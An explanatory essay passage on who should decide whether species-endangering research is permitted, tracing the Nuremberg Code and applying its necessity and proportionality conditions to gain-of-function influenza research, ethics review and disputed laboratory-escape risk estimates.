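# Who should decide whether species-endangering research is permitted, and on what basis

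## What counts as species-endangering research, and what does the Nuremberg Code require?

Species-endangering research is research that could kill much or all of humanity through an accident, misuse, or the intended use of its results. The phrase comes from George Annas, a scholar of health law and bioethics at Boston University. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, experiments that make germs more dangerous, large-scale intervention in the climate, and artificial intelligence. The most famous rules for dangerous experiments are the ten principles of the Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 in their judgment of Nazi doctors. Those principles concern human subjects, the people on whom researchers experiment, but species-endangering research also threatens bystanders, who take no part in a study and may never hear of it.

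Annas (2024), in *The Nuremberg Code isn't just for prosecuting Nazis*, defends the Code and holds that physicians who do research have both an ethical and a legal duty to follow it. He also warns that the public cannot expect the Code to protect it against every kind of research or weapons development, so he asks who gets to decide whether species-endangering research should be done, and on what basis. He answers that such research should require multinational, democratic debate and approval, but he doesn't describe the body that would hold the debate or give the approval. He does agree with critics that some experiments on germs are dangerous enough to outlaw altogether.

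### Where the Code came from

After the main Nuremberg trial of Germany's leaders, the United States held twelve more trials there before American judges. The first was the Doctors' Trial, whose defendants were 20 physicians and 3 administrators. Military Tribunal I's *Judgment* summarises the indictment, which lists a dozen kinds of experiment on concentration camp prisoners. At Dachau, experimenters put prisoners in low-pressure chambers to find out how high a pilot could fly and survive, kept others in ice water for up to three hours, and used more than 1,000 people against their will in malaria research. At Buchenwald, they infected healthy prisoners with typhus only to keep the germ alive, and over 90 percent of those prisoners died. The trial took 139 days. The judges convicted 16 defendants, sentenced seven of them to death and acquitted the other seven defendants, according to *Fifty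 Years Later*, a history of the Code by the ethicist Evelyne Shuster (1997).

The Nuremberg court did not need a theory of research ethics to convict people of murder, but it ended up with one because of the defence's arguments. Defence lawyers pointed out that other countries had also run dangerous experiments on prisoners, citing malaria research in the United States. They also argued that the good of the state comes before the good of the individual. The prosecution's first ethics witness, the German psychiatrist Werner Leibbrand, made the prosecution's task harder by replying that the American research was wrong too, since prisoners cannot really volunteer. As Shuster tells it, the prosecution then had to show under what conditions risky research on people is permissible.

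The prosecution turned to Andrew Ivy, an eminent American physiologist. Ivy defended the malaria experiments on the ground that the prisoners had volunteered and knew the hazards. He also told the court that nothing could justify killing five people to save five hundred. In his view, people may accept a grave risk for themselves, but no one may impose it on them for the sake of a large benefit to others. Under cross-examination he conceded that the American Medical Association had adopted its principles on human experiments only in December 1946, expressly for the trial. He also said, wrongly, that no written principles had existed anywhere before. The German interior ministry had issued rules in 1931. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* judges them considerably more comprehensive than the Code, though they did not stop the experiments in the camps.

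The judges took much of their wording from Ivy and from Leo Alexander, an American psychiatrist who advised the prosecution. They made the language on consent more demanding and added the subject's right to end the experiment, which neither man had proposed. Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 1* records Judge Harold Sebring reading out the resulting code on 19 August 1947, under the heading "Permissible Medical Experiments".

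### What the ten points require

**Consent and withdrawal (points 1 and 9).** The Code begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential." The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, must choose freely, without force, fraud or pressure, and must understand enough to make a real decision. The researcher must therefore explain beforehand the experiment's purpose, length and method, the hazards one can reasonably expect, and the possible effects on the subject's health. Everyone who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent and cannot delegate that duty.

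Point 9 allows the subject to end the experiment if he has reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to him. Annas describes this as a right to withdraw at any time, but the text is slightly narrower, though it leaves the judgment to the subject. Ivy admitted at the trial that the right may be useless in some studies, because a person whom the researchers have already infected with malaria cannot withdraw from the infection.

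**Justification (points 2, 3 and 6).** Point 2, the necessity condition, is that an experiment should be expected to yield results that benefit society and that no other method could produce, and should not be random or unnecessary. Point 3 is that it should be based on animal experiments and knowledge of how the disease progresses, so that the expected results justify doing it.

Point 6, the proportionality condition, says that the risk must never exceed the level "determined by the humanitarian importance of the problem" that the experiment is meant to solve. This limit applies even when subjects consent, so a trivial study cannot justify exposing a willing volunteer to serious danger. But the judges gave no way to measure either the risk or the importance, and they did not explain how to treat an experiment on a very important problem that has little chance of solving it. A sensible doctor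 can perhaps manage without such guidance when there are a handful of subjects and the disease is known, but this is much harder when millions of people could die and nobody knows the odds.

**Safety and the duty to stop (points 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10).** Researchers must avoid all unnecessary suffering and injury, be scientifically qualified, and prepare well enough to protect the subject against "even remote possibilities of injury, disability, or death". Point 5 forbids any experiment if there is reason beforehand to expect death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," where the experimenting physicians are also subjects. Point 10 requires the scientist in charge to stop at any stage if there is probable cause to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject.

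On Annas's question about who decides, these ten points let the subject refuse and leave every other judgment to the scientist. The Code does not require a licence or advance approval from a committee or public authority. The only outside check in view is a court, like the one that had just tried the defendants, which sits after the damage is done.

### Its standing in law

Right after the tenth point, the judges said that they were concerned only with requirements that were legal in nature or that helped them determine criminal guilt, and that anything further lay outside their competence. They did not sort the ten points into legal and merely ethical ones. Annas notes that no later international court has tried anyone for human experimentation, so none has had occasion to revise the text. Shuster adds that by 1997 no nation had adopted the whole Code as law and no major medical association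 had adopted it as its ethics.

Parts of the Code did enter international law. Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, provides that "no one shall be subjected without his free consent to medical or scientific experimentation". The rule binds the states that join the treaty. It has no exceptions, and governments may not suspend it even in a public emergency. The article *Back to WHAT?* recounts that the drafters rejected a proposal to allow compulsory measures in the interest of community health because they feared abuse.

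In February 1953, the United States Department of Defense adopted nearly all of the Code, almost word for word, for research on defence against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics* (Moreno, 1997) reports that officials had argued for two years over experiments on volunteers when a Pentagon lawyer, Stephen Jackson, concluded in October 1952 that the department had to apply the principles in full because they "already had international juridical sanction". The resulting memorandum, *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (Department of Defense, 1953), was stricter than the Code in some respects. It required written consent before a witness, dropped the exception for physicians who experimented on themselves, and required the secretary of the military department concerned to approve each experiment.

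Practice lagged behind. The army issued its own version in June 1953 but never described which kinds of experiment needed approval, which allowed "selective compliance", according to the National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993). American courts gave the Code little weight. When Moreno wrote, the Supreme Court had commented on it in only one case, brought by an army sergeant who tried to sue the government over illegal drug experiments, and only in the dissent. Many doctors thought the Code had nothing to do with them. In the physician Jay Katz's summary, which Moreno quotes, they saw it as a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary one for ordinary physicians.

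The 1953 memorandum governed work on agents that could kill whole populations, but it protected only the volunteers. Interviewed for The MIT Press Reader's *Bioethics Was Forged in Horror. It Can Be Lost the Same Way*, Moreno attributes bioethics' wider focus on research subjects to the period in which the field developed, when people worried about experiments on human beings and not about a public health catastrophe.

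### How the Declaration of Helsinki differs

In 1964 the World Medical Association, an international body of physicians, adopted the *Declaration of Helsinki*, which gave doctors who disliked a code written by judges an alternative. The Declaration has been revised many times, most recently in October 2024, while the Code has never been revised. Annas contrasts the Code, which judges wrote for use in a courtroom, with the Declaration, which physicians wrote for physicians. He objects that the Declaration permitted exceptions to informed consent, for instance where the physician believed that withholding information was in the subject's medical interest.

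In Shuster's somewhat different account, the Code deals with the rights of subjects and the Declaration with the obligations of investigators. The Declaration also provided for review by other experts, which sometimes supplemented consent and sometimes threatened to replace it. Both documents served as models for the US federal regulations, which require consent and prior approval by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee at the hospital or research institution with at least one member from the community. Someone besides the scientist therefore now decides beforehand. But the Declaration still covers only medical research involving human participants, and whether any of these rules can be extended to bystanders is a separate question.

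### Terms from the dispute over dangerous biology

Much of the vocabulary of this subject comes from research on germs.

*Dual-use research* is research whose results can be used for good or harm. For example, a study of how a virus evades a vaccine may help people improve the vaccine or defeat it.

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it raises no safety concerns, such as altering a bacterium so that it produces human insulin. The American Society for Microbiology calls the experiments that do raise them "an extremely small subset" of the field, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*. The dispute is about that subset, which includes work that would make a bird flu virus pass easily between mammals. Researchers usually hope to learn what a dangerous strain would look like and prepare a countermeasure.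 The danger, as Annas describes it, is that the strain escapes before the countermeasure exists.

A *potential pandemic pathogen* is a virulent agent that is likely to spread among humans who have little immunity to it. The virus that causes COVID-19 was one at the end of 2019, when almost nobody had been exposed to it.

*Biosafety* is protection against accidental release, using measures such as filtered air and sealed cabinets. *Biosecurity* is protection against theft and deliberate misuse, using measures such as locked freezers and background checks on staff. A laboratory can be good at one and bad at the other, because a scientist with bad intentions can defeat biosecurity while following every biosafety rule.

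Governments have to turn such terms into definitions that officials can apply. The United States Government (2026) did this in a July 2026 policy that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To meet the definition, research must be intended to achieve, actually achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, among them greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, a changed range of hosts, and the re-creation of an extinct agent. It must also be work that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". That threshold is far lower than a threat to the survival of the species, so the definition can cover research on a crop disease that would ruin farmers without killing anyone.

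### Three scales of harm

The word "species" in Annas's phrase covers three outcomes of very different severity. In the least severe, an accident or attack kills thousands or even millions of people, but most of humanity survives and its institutions keep working. COVID-19, whatever its origin, was a disaster of this size. A global catastrophe would kill a large share of the world's population or wreck the systems that feed and govern it, but leave survivors who might rebuild. Large-scale nuclear war is the standard example. The third outcome is extinction, in which no one survives.

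Annas writes that artificial intelligence and climate engineering could pose "lethal dangers to all humans, not just some humans". This could mean that any of us might die, as in a pandemic, or that all of us would. A good deal of research is dangerous in the first sense, but the second is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, yet the great majority of humanity survived. A laboratory strain might do worse, but to cause extinction it would have to reach even isolated populations and leave too few survivors anywhere for the species to continue. Much of the research that people call species-endangering therefore threatens many deaths or a global catastrophe, but does not clearly threaten extinction. Strictly speaking, research that could cause many deaths but nothing worse is not species-endangering, though it is often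 called that in public argument.

The difference affects which mistakes a decision-maker can recover from. After a laboratory accident that kills thousands, a government can hold an inquiry, compensate families and tighten its rules, and its next decision will be better informed. A global catastrophe might leave no government able to do this, and extinction would leave no one to learn from the mistake. But a regulator who treats every risky experiment as a threat to the species will forbid work that could have prevented many deaths from ordinary causes.

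## Can rules written for human subjects protect people who are not subjects?

In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1, a highly lethal bird flu virus, so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals whose flu is most like ours. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve in nature to spread from person to person. The experiments had no human subjects, so the rules that descend from the Nuremberg Code did not apply. Yet if the altered virus had escaped, it might have killed people in every country.

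### The argument for extending the Code

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, applied the Nuremberg Code to this kind of work. Both are epidemiologists, at Harvard and Yale. They quote the proportionality condition and the necessity condition, and argue that the principle behind the Code holds "a fortiori", or all the more strongly, for research that puts the public at risk. They make the point in a single sentence. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

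1. Under the Code, a researcher may expose an informed volunteer to danger only if the experiment is necessary and the risk is in proportion to the importance of the problem.
2. The volunteer's consent does not lift either condition. Both protect people who have already agreed.
3. Members of the public have agreed to nothing, and a pandemic would reach far more of them than any medical study enrols.
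4. A risk to the public must therefore meet at least the same two conditions.

Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015) argue in *The Ethics of Biosafety Considerations in Gain-of-Function Research* that research ethics has concentrated on human subjects and left laboratory accidents to occupational health, as if only the staff were in danger. That division fails when an accident could start a pandemic. They accept that the Nuremberg Code's principles ordinarily apply only to research on human subjects. But they treat necessity and proportionality as broad principles that recur in later documents on research ethics, so their case doesn't depend on the legal standing of the 1947 judgment that set out the Code.

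At least part of the reason for limiting the risk to subjects applies to bystanders too. A sceptic could object that the Code may be strict because the experimenter uses another person's body to gain knowledge, and the subject trusts him. A virologist who works with ferrets does nothing to the people in the street outside, so on this view ordinary safety law should protect them, as it should the neighbours of a chemical plant. But the Code limits the risk even to a volunteer who understands everything and is eager to go ahead, so at least part of its purpose must be to prevent harm, and a virus does the same harm to a bystander as to a volunteer.

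A different limitation of the argument is that the extension gives the public less protection than volunteers get, even though the public has not agreed to anything. The two conditions protect both groups, but only volunteers can also refuse.

### The ten points applied to one experiment

The table applies each point of the Code to an experiment meant to make avian influenza transmissible between mammals. The experiment takes place in a high-containment laboratory with a small staff and no human subjects.

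| Point of the Code | Applied to the influenza experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary consent | The staff can consent to their own risk. Nobody can obtain consent from everyone whom an escaped virus might infect. | Fails |
| 2. Necessity | Researchers must expect a benefit to society that no other method could produce. People disagree about which other methods count. | Carries over |
| 3. Prior animal experiments | Animal work comes first in medicine in order to spare people. Here the animal work creates the danger, so safer research must come before it. | Changes meaning |
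| 4. No unnecessary suffering or injury | Researchers must use the least dangerous strain and the strictest containment that the work allows. | Carries over |
| 5. No experiment if there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury will occur | A pandemic is possible but unlikely in any one experiment. The exception for physicians who experiment on themselves is useless, because an infected researcher can infect others. | Changes meaning |
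| 6. Proportionality | The risk now includes deaths across the whole population. | Carries over |
| 7. Preparation against even remote possibilities of harm | This becomes a demand for containment, monitoring of staff and plans for an outbreak. | Carries over |
| 8. Qualified scientists | The team needs skill in biosafety as well as virology. | Carries over |
| 9. The subject's right to end the experiment | A bystander may not know about the experiment and has no way to stop it. | Fails |
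| 10. The scientist's duty to stop | The scientist can halt the work and destroy the strain, but cannot call back an outbreak or a published result. | Changes meaning |

The two points that fail are the only two that give any power to the person at risk. Extending the Code to the public in this way therefore provides standards for a good decision but leaves nobody outside the laboratory to make it.

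Point 5 causes trouble because it depends on whether there is reason to believe that a death will occur. If that means a death must be likely, the rule will hardly ever stop an influenza experiment, since the chance of a pandemic from any single study is small. If a bare possibility is enough, the rule forbids all work on dangerous germs, including work on vaccines. Requiring that a death be likely does little damage in a medical experiment, because the few people at risk have agreed to a known danger. But it gives a population very little protection, because the outcome that matters to them is an unlikely one.

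Point 6 of the Code also applies to people who are not subjects, but someone has to decide what to weigh, because the Code deals with one experiment at a time. CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), a reply to the influenza researchers Fouchier and Kawaoka, accepts that a release from a particular well-run laboratory is unlikely, but adds that the likelihood multiplies as more laboratories take up the work. A hundred experiments could each look proportionate while the programme as a whole does not, and the Code gives a scientist running one of them no reason to consider the others.

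### Consent and withdrawal for a whole population

The philosopher van de Poel (2015) explains in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* why informed consent works badly for technologies that impose collective risks. It may be impossible to identify everyone whom a technology could affect. Even if they could all be asked, each person would hold a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. Consent also requires information that may not exist. Doctors usually know at least the possible effects of a treatment, but a new technology has some dangers that nobody knows about.

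The veto is the most serious of these problems for influenza research. Among eight billion people, somebody would certainly refuse, so requiring everyone's consent amounts to a ban. A ban would also harm people without their consent if the research would have prevented a natural pandemic.

Withdrawal is no easier. A volunteer in a drug trial can stop taking the drug, but nobody can withdraw from an infection, as Ivy admitted about malaria. A new influenza virus could put everybody in that position. A bystander could at most move away from the laboratory beforehand, which would not protect them from a disease spread by air travel.

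One proposed solution is consent by proxy. As van de Poel recounts, the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger suggested that developers should publish the relevant information widely and in plain language, and that a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to the risk should consent on those people's behalf. But they left it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would again let one person veto the project, while under majority rule those who lose the vote have not consented in any ordinary sense. Van de Poel thinks majority approval may still be justifiable, but as a different way of respecting people's autonomy.

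He bases his alternative on the idea that introducing a new technology into society is an experiment on society. To find out what makes such an experiment acceptable, he went through the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the approval criteria in the American regulations on human subjects, and assigned almost every article to one or more moral principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He found no specific duty of justice in the Nuremberg Code, which, unlike the later documents, has nothing about sharing risks and benefits fairly.

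Van de Poel derived sixteen conditions for new technology from these articles. Several follow the research codes closely. The people in charge must first try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, must monitor the experiment, and must be able and willing to stop it. Others are new, such as the condition that a technology should spread gradually so that mistakes stay small. Instead of individual consent, he requires that the people affected be informed and have some influence over the experiment, and that "democratically legitimized bodies" approve it. He worries that a majority might sacrifice a minority, so he adds a right to withdraw, protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. He regards the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist.

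This supplies the decision-maker that the extended Code lacks, but much of the rest suits driverless cars better than pathogens. A city can admit ten driverless cars and observe the results before admitting a hundred, but a pandemic can't be introduced in stages. The first condition also assumes that a technology can be studied safely in the laboratory before society is exposed to it, but in influenza research the danger begins in the laboratory. The right to withdraw is as meaningless here as point 9 of the Code.

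Van de Poel also drops the comparison of risks with benefits, since people who introduce a new technology seldom know enough to make it. He requires only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit. Lipsitch and Galvani, by contrast, ask for a rigorous, quantitative and impartial assessment of risks and benefits before any further experiments. Van de Poel is right that nobody may have the numbers for such an assessment. But his requirement is too weak for research that might kill millions. It would exclude very little, since almost any competent scientist can reasonably expect some benefit from a study.

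### Must a safer alternative answer the same question?

The necessity condition looks like the easiest part of the Code to extend, and the US government adopted a version of it in February 2013, when the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for deciding which H5N1 experiments to fund. One of its conditions was that there be "no feasible alternative methods to address the same scientific question" at less risk. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the framework became the basis of all later US government policies on research that makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous.

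Lipsitch and Galvani point out that the Code sets a broader test. Its second point concerns results "for the good of society", so the right comparison is between ways of protecting public health. They ask what an experiment offers that the same money could not achieve through safer research. Suppose a team proposes to find out which genetic changes would let a particular bird virus spread among mammals. There may be no safer way to answer exactly that question, but if the purpose is to have a vaccine ready, work on a vaccine that protects against many strains may serve it better. Under the Code, that work counts as an alternative.

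Supporters of the ferret experiments claimed they would improve vaccines and surveillance of viruses in nature, but Lipsitch and Galvani dispute both benefits. They note that many vaccines were developed without detailed knowledge of how the germ spreads. A laboratory can explore only a few of the ways a virus might adapt, so a stockpiled vaccine might not match the strain that eventually emerges. The same genetic change can also have different effects in different strains, which makes a list of genetic warning signs unreliable for surveillance.

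Lipsitch and Galvani counted more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu between 2008 and 2013, involving over five million birds. The main American database received only about 1,400 full or partial genetic sequences of H5N1 from birds over those years, and most were more than eight months old when they became public. Knowing better what to look for would not help much when sequences arrive so late. Even clear warnings had produced little action. Most live bird markets in China stayed open although another bird flu virus, H7N9, was already infecting people. Lipsitch and Galvani recommend computer models of viral proteins, studies of single proteins outside any live virus, comparisons of existing human and bird viruses, and faster vaccine production. They admit that a full understanding of transmission will eventually require intact viruses.

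The government kept the "same question" wording in the principles it adopted in 2017, when it ended a three-year pause in funding for such work. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, argues that this wording is far too permissive. He observes that in the life sciences, a change of method usually changes the question. Studying one viral protein answers a slightly different question from studying a whole virus in ferrets, even if both would help to prevent the same pandemic. Almost any dangerous experiment can therefore pass, because no other method would answer the question exactly as the researcher has put it.

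Evans wants reviewers to compare experiments by the ends they serve. In support, he cites a study of benefits that the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific carried out during the funding pause. Gryphon found gain-of-function work uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals in influenza research, and for 3 of 13 in research on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. For those 12 goals, though, no other approach would do as well. Evans allows for such cases, and thinks that research to develop an animal in which scientists could study MERS may have been justified. Officials let that work resume early in the pause.

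Supporters of the experiments point out that safer studies can suggest that a virus might become able to spread among mammals, but only making the virus proves that it can. Evans doesn't deny that proof has value. He replies that they defend the work by its benefits for vaccines and surveillance, so reviewers may ask whether something else would deliver those benefits.

Evans considers other defences of the rule. Some people would say that policymakers shouldn't choose between scientific questions. He answers that funders do this whenever they set priorities. Others appeal to scientific freedom. Evans agrees that it matters for its own sake, but he argues that society already limits it to protect human subjects, and that asking a scientist to choose the safer of two related questions is a mild restriction. A government advisory board had suggested a looser test, under which an alternative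 need only provide the "same or very similar information". Evans replies that nobody can judge similarity without first saying what the information is for, so the test still depends on the public health goal.

The remaining defence is that the proportionality condition will do the job alone: if an experiment's benefits outweigh its risks, why compare it with anything? Evans answers with invented numbers. Suppose an experiment has a 90 percent chance of producing a vaccine that saves 10 million people and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion. On average it saves 9 million lives and costs 100,000, a net gain of 8.9 million. A second experiment has the same probabilities but would save 9.9 million people or kill 10 million, which gives a net gain of 8.909 million. Both pass a test that asks only whether benefits exceed risks, yet the second is better by 9,000 lives.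 (Evans prints 9,090, a slip.)

The example shows that comparing alternatives matters, but the margin is thin. If the second vaccine saved 9.88 million people instead of 9.9 million, the same calculation would favour the experiment that might kill a billion. Comparing alternatives does not by itself give special weight to avoiding a catastrophe. Whether catastrophe deserves that weight depends on how we should treat a small chance of an enormous loss, which the necessity condition leaves open.

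In *Gain-of-Function Research*, a report commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, Selgelid (2016) avoids the "same question" problem in another way. He asks how confident we can be that no less risky research would be "equally beneficial". This is one of eight dimensions on which a study can do better or worse, along with proportionality, justice, democratic governance and international acceptance. He places each study on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable, and deliberately sets no conditions that every study must meet. This is realistic about uncertainty, since reviewers will rarely know for sure that no alternative exists. But a funding official still has to decide where on the spectrum to stop funding studies, and an applicant can always use a strong score on one dimension to offset a weak one on another. Under the Code, the risk must never exceed the importance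 of the problem, whatever the study's other merits.

### What American ethics review leaves out

Today's IRBs could in principle apply some of these tests, but their rules don't direct them to. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), called the Common Rule because many agencies share it, covers research "involving human subjects". A human subject is a living person from whom an investigator obtains information or samples, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. A person who would catch a virus if it escaped is not a subject, so the rule does not require an IRB to review a study of that virus in ferrets.

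When a study does have subjects, the IRB must find that the risks to them are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and to "the importance of the knowledge" that the study may produce. The same paragraph excludes "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" from the risks the board should consider, and gives effects on public policy as an example. The board therefore counts the value of the knowledge in the study's favour but ignores harm from its later use.

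This exclusion prevents a board from blocking a study of crime or schooling because its members dislike the laws that might follow. But it also rules out the central worry about dual-use research, that somebody will use a published result to make a weapon. The exclusion does not cover accidents, since a virus escaping from a freezer is not an application of knowledge. Boards don't consider accidents of that kind either, because the approval criteria refer only to risks to subjects. The head of a federal department may, however, require research outside the policy to comply with some or all of it. That would bring a ferret study before an IRB, but the board's criteria would still be about risks to human subjects, even though the study has no human subjects.

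SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, examined the risks to bystanders in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022). For example, a volunteer in a vaccine study may infect the rest of the household, and a patient in a gene therapy trial may shed the virus that carries the gene. The committee also cited the Public Health Service's syphilis study at Tuskegee. From 1975, the US government paid reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably caught the disease from the men in the study. The committee concluded that institutional review boards should identify risks to people outside a study and try to reduce them, and noted that many boards already do so without clear instruction in the regulations.

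But it limited this duty in ways that suit risks to a household better than risks to a population. It advised IRBs to review risks to bystanders only when they exceed "minimal risk", roughly the danger of daily life. In Evans's invented example, a study has a 0.01 percent chance of killing a billion people in a world of eight billion, which gives each person a one in 80,000 chance of dying. Many people run a bigger risk than that on the roads every year. A board that considered the risk to each bystander separately might therefore approve the study, even though its expected death toll is 100,000.

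The committee also asks how directly a harm follows from the research. If a subject infects a relative, the research is the direct cause. The committee considers a harm that depends on a chain of events too remote for an IRB to consider, and calls the exclusion of long-range effects a "useful boundary". But a pandemic is a chain of infections, each as direct as the first, and the committee gives no rule for where along the chain the IRB's duty ends.

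Australia's national guidelines, which the committee quotes, go further for transplants of animal organs into people. Ethics committees that review these transplants must consider the danger to close contacts and others outside the study, including possible "catastrophic harm" if an animal disease crossed over. So a body that reviews research on human subjects can be required to consider the risk of an epidemic. Even then, the ethics committee has authority only because the transplant patient is a subject.

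### Overreach and competence

One worry about extending the Code is that it would cover every risky activity, since most research carries some danger to outsiders. Lipsitch and Galvani narrow the scope by calling for heightened scrutiny of experiments with a germ that is likely to spread efficiently among humans, causes serious disease, meets little existing immunity and differs genetically from anything now circulating. Experiments with smallpox or SARS would qualify. Anthrax is deadly, but experiments with it would not qualify because it does not spread readily from person to person. Lipsitch and Galvani also exempt isolating and describing viruses found in nature. Evans and colleagues likewise describe the research they have in mind as a small but important class.

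These criteria keep the burden on biologists small, but they don't fully meet the objection, because the moral argument isn't specific to germs. If people who haven't consented deserve the protection of necessity and proportionality, they deserve it against any experiment. It seems better to accept this. A small risk is easy to justify, so the two conditions require only ordinary care from the driver with the samples. Only the formal review needs a threshold, and the four criteria provide one for pathogens. Immunity and transmission between people have no meaning in climate engineering or artificial intelligence, so extending the Code to those fields would require new criteria.

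The other common objection is that ethics committees lack the necessary expertise. An IRB knows about consent forms and the treatment of volunteers, but it may have no member who can estimate the chance of a laboratory escape or judge whether a different experiment would lead to the same vaccine. Evans reports that practitioners have criticised earlier dual-use rules for demanding analysis beyond the skills of any institutional oversight body. SACHRP takes seriously the related complaint of "mission creep", in which IRBs take on so many duties that they neglect the subjects they exist to protect. It proposes that IRBs rely on specialists, such as the committees that already review radiation and biological hazards at many institutions.

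Evans proposes that governments pay for comparative studies that sort experiments by risk and record when a dangerous one is justified. Reviewers would gradually build up something like case law, so each committee would not have to start from nothing. He suggests the MERS animal research as a precedent for allowing an experiment, and as a precedent against, an experiment that made a bird flu virus transmissible between mammals although nobody had ever recorded that virus in a mammal.

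This would help with expertise, and the objection is about who should apply the conditions, not whether they are right. But the job requires more than expertise. Lipsitch and Galvani want the assessment to be part of an international discussion that is not dominated by people with an interest in performing or funding the research. An IRB usually belongs to the institution that would receive the grant, so it would be badly placed to lead that discussion even if every member were a virologist.

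## How likely is a catastrophe, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Anyone who applies the proportionality condition to a whole population needs to know roughly how big the risk is. Published estimates of how often a single laboratory experimenting with influenza would start a pandemic range from about once in a thousand years to less than once in 33 billion years. The highest and lowest estimates draw on the same American accident records, so most of the gap comes from different assumptions.

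### Ten laboratories for ten years

Lipsitch and Galvani imagine a research programme in which ten laboratories each operate for ten years, a total of 100 laboratory-years. The laboratories work to American standards at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four grades. Lipsitch and Galvani assume two staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. The chance of no infections during the programme is therefore 0.998 to the power of 100, or about 82 percent, and the chance of at least one is about 18 percent.

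Lipsitch and Galvani cite simple models in which one accidental influenza infection has a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplying that by the programme's 18 percent chance of an infection gives a risk of roughly 1 to 11 percent that the programme starts an outbreak.

The infection rate comes from reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 2004 and 2010, which record four infections in level 3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. The true rate for level 3 is probably higher, because those laboratory-years also include laboratories at levels 2 and 4, and no separate count for level 3 is publicly available. But none of the reported infections involved a virus, so the rate may not apply to influenza work at all. The modelling study *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of the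 11 people infected at any level in those years infected anyone else, but this is little reassurance about influenza, again because no virus was involved.

The range of 1 to 11 percent for the chance of an outbreak comes from models, not observed escapes. In these models, each infected person infects a random number of others, and a chain of infections can die out by luck. The result depends on how contagious the virus is among people, which nobody knows for a strain that has only infected ferrets. Health officials might contain an outbreak before it became a pandemic, so the chance of a pandemic is lower than the chance of an outbreak.

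### How the estimates came to differ by a factor of 30 million

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made a similar calculation for one laboratory. As Selgelid relates, they put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year and the death toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion. They multiplied the two to get an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The lower figure pairs the smaller death toll with the larger probability. The smaller probability would give 200.)

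They also used a second set of records, from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose level 3 laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about a 1 percent chance of infection per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time staff would have an infection every ten years on average, whereas the CDC records imply one every 500 years, a fiftyfold difference between the critics' own two sources.

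Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two original ferret experiments, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He objected that historical averages ignore the precautions in his Rotterdam laboratory. He started from the CDC records, which showed no viral infections, and took this to mean fewer than one per 70,000 worker-years. He then lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution, and once more because he expected the virus to spread less well in people. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every step.

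| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduction | The critics' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training, staff working in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary. |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 times | The vaccine may not work on an altered strain, and many workers in the accident records were already vaccinated. |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | Somebody has to notice the exposure. |
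| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated staff | 100 times | The evidence supports a factor of 5 to 8 at best. |
| Quarantine | 100 times | Somebody has to detect the infection before it spreads. |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 times | The experiments were meant to show what might spread in people. |

Together these factors divide the risk by almost three million. Fouchier estimates that a laboratory with ten workers would have less than one escape with onward transmission every 33 billion years. He admits that nobody has exact figures for how well individual safety measures work, and calls his own figures conservative.

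The starting point is also too low. When an event has never happened, the usual statistical upper limit on its annual rate is three divided by the number of years observed, not one divided by that number. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had been level 3 work on viruses, which they were not, the limit would be about 0.15 percent a year, close to the 0.2 percent that Fouchier wanted to replace.

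The more serious problem is that the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and one mistake can defeat them all. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three incidents at the CDC, involving anthrax, Ebola and bird flu, in which staff sent out material that they wrongly believed was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated workers at the sending laboratory could not protect the people who opened the package at the receiving one.

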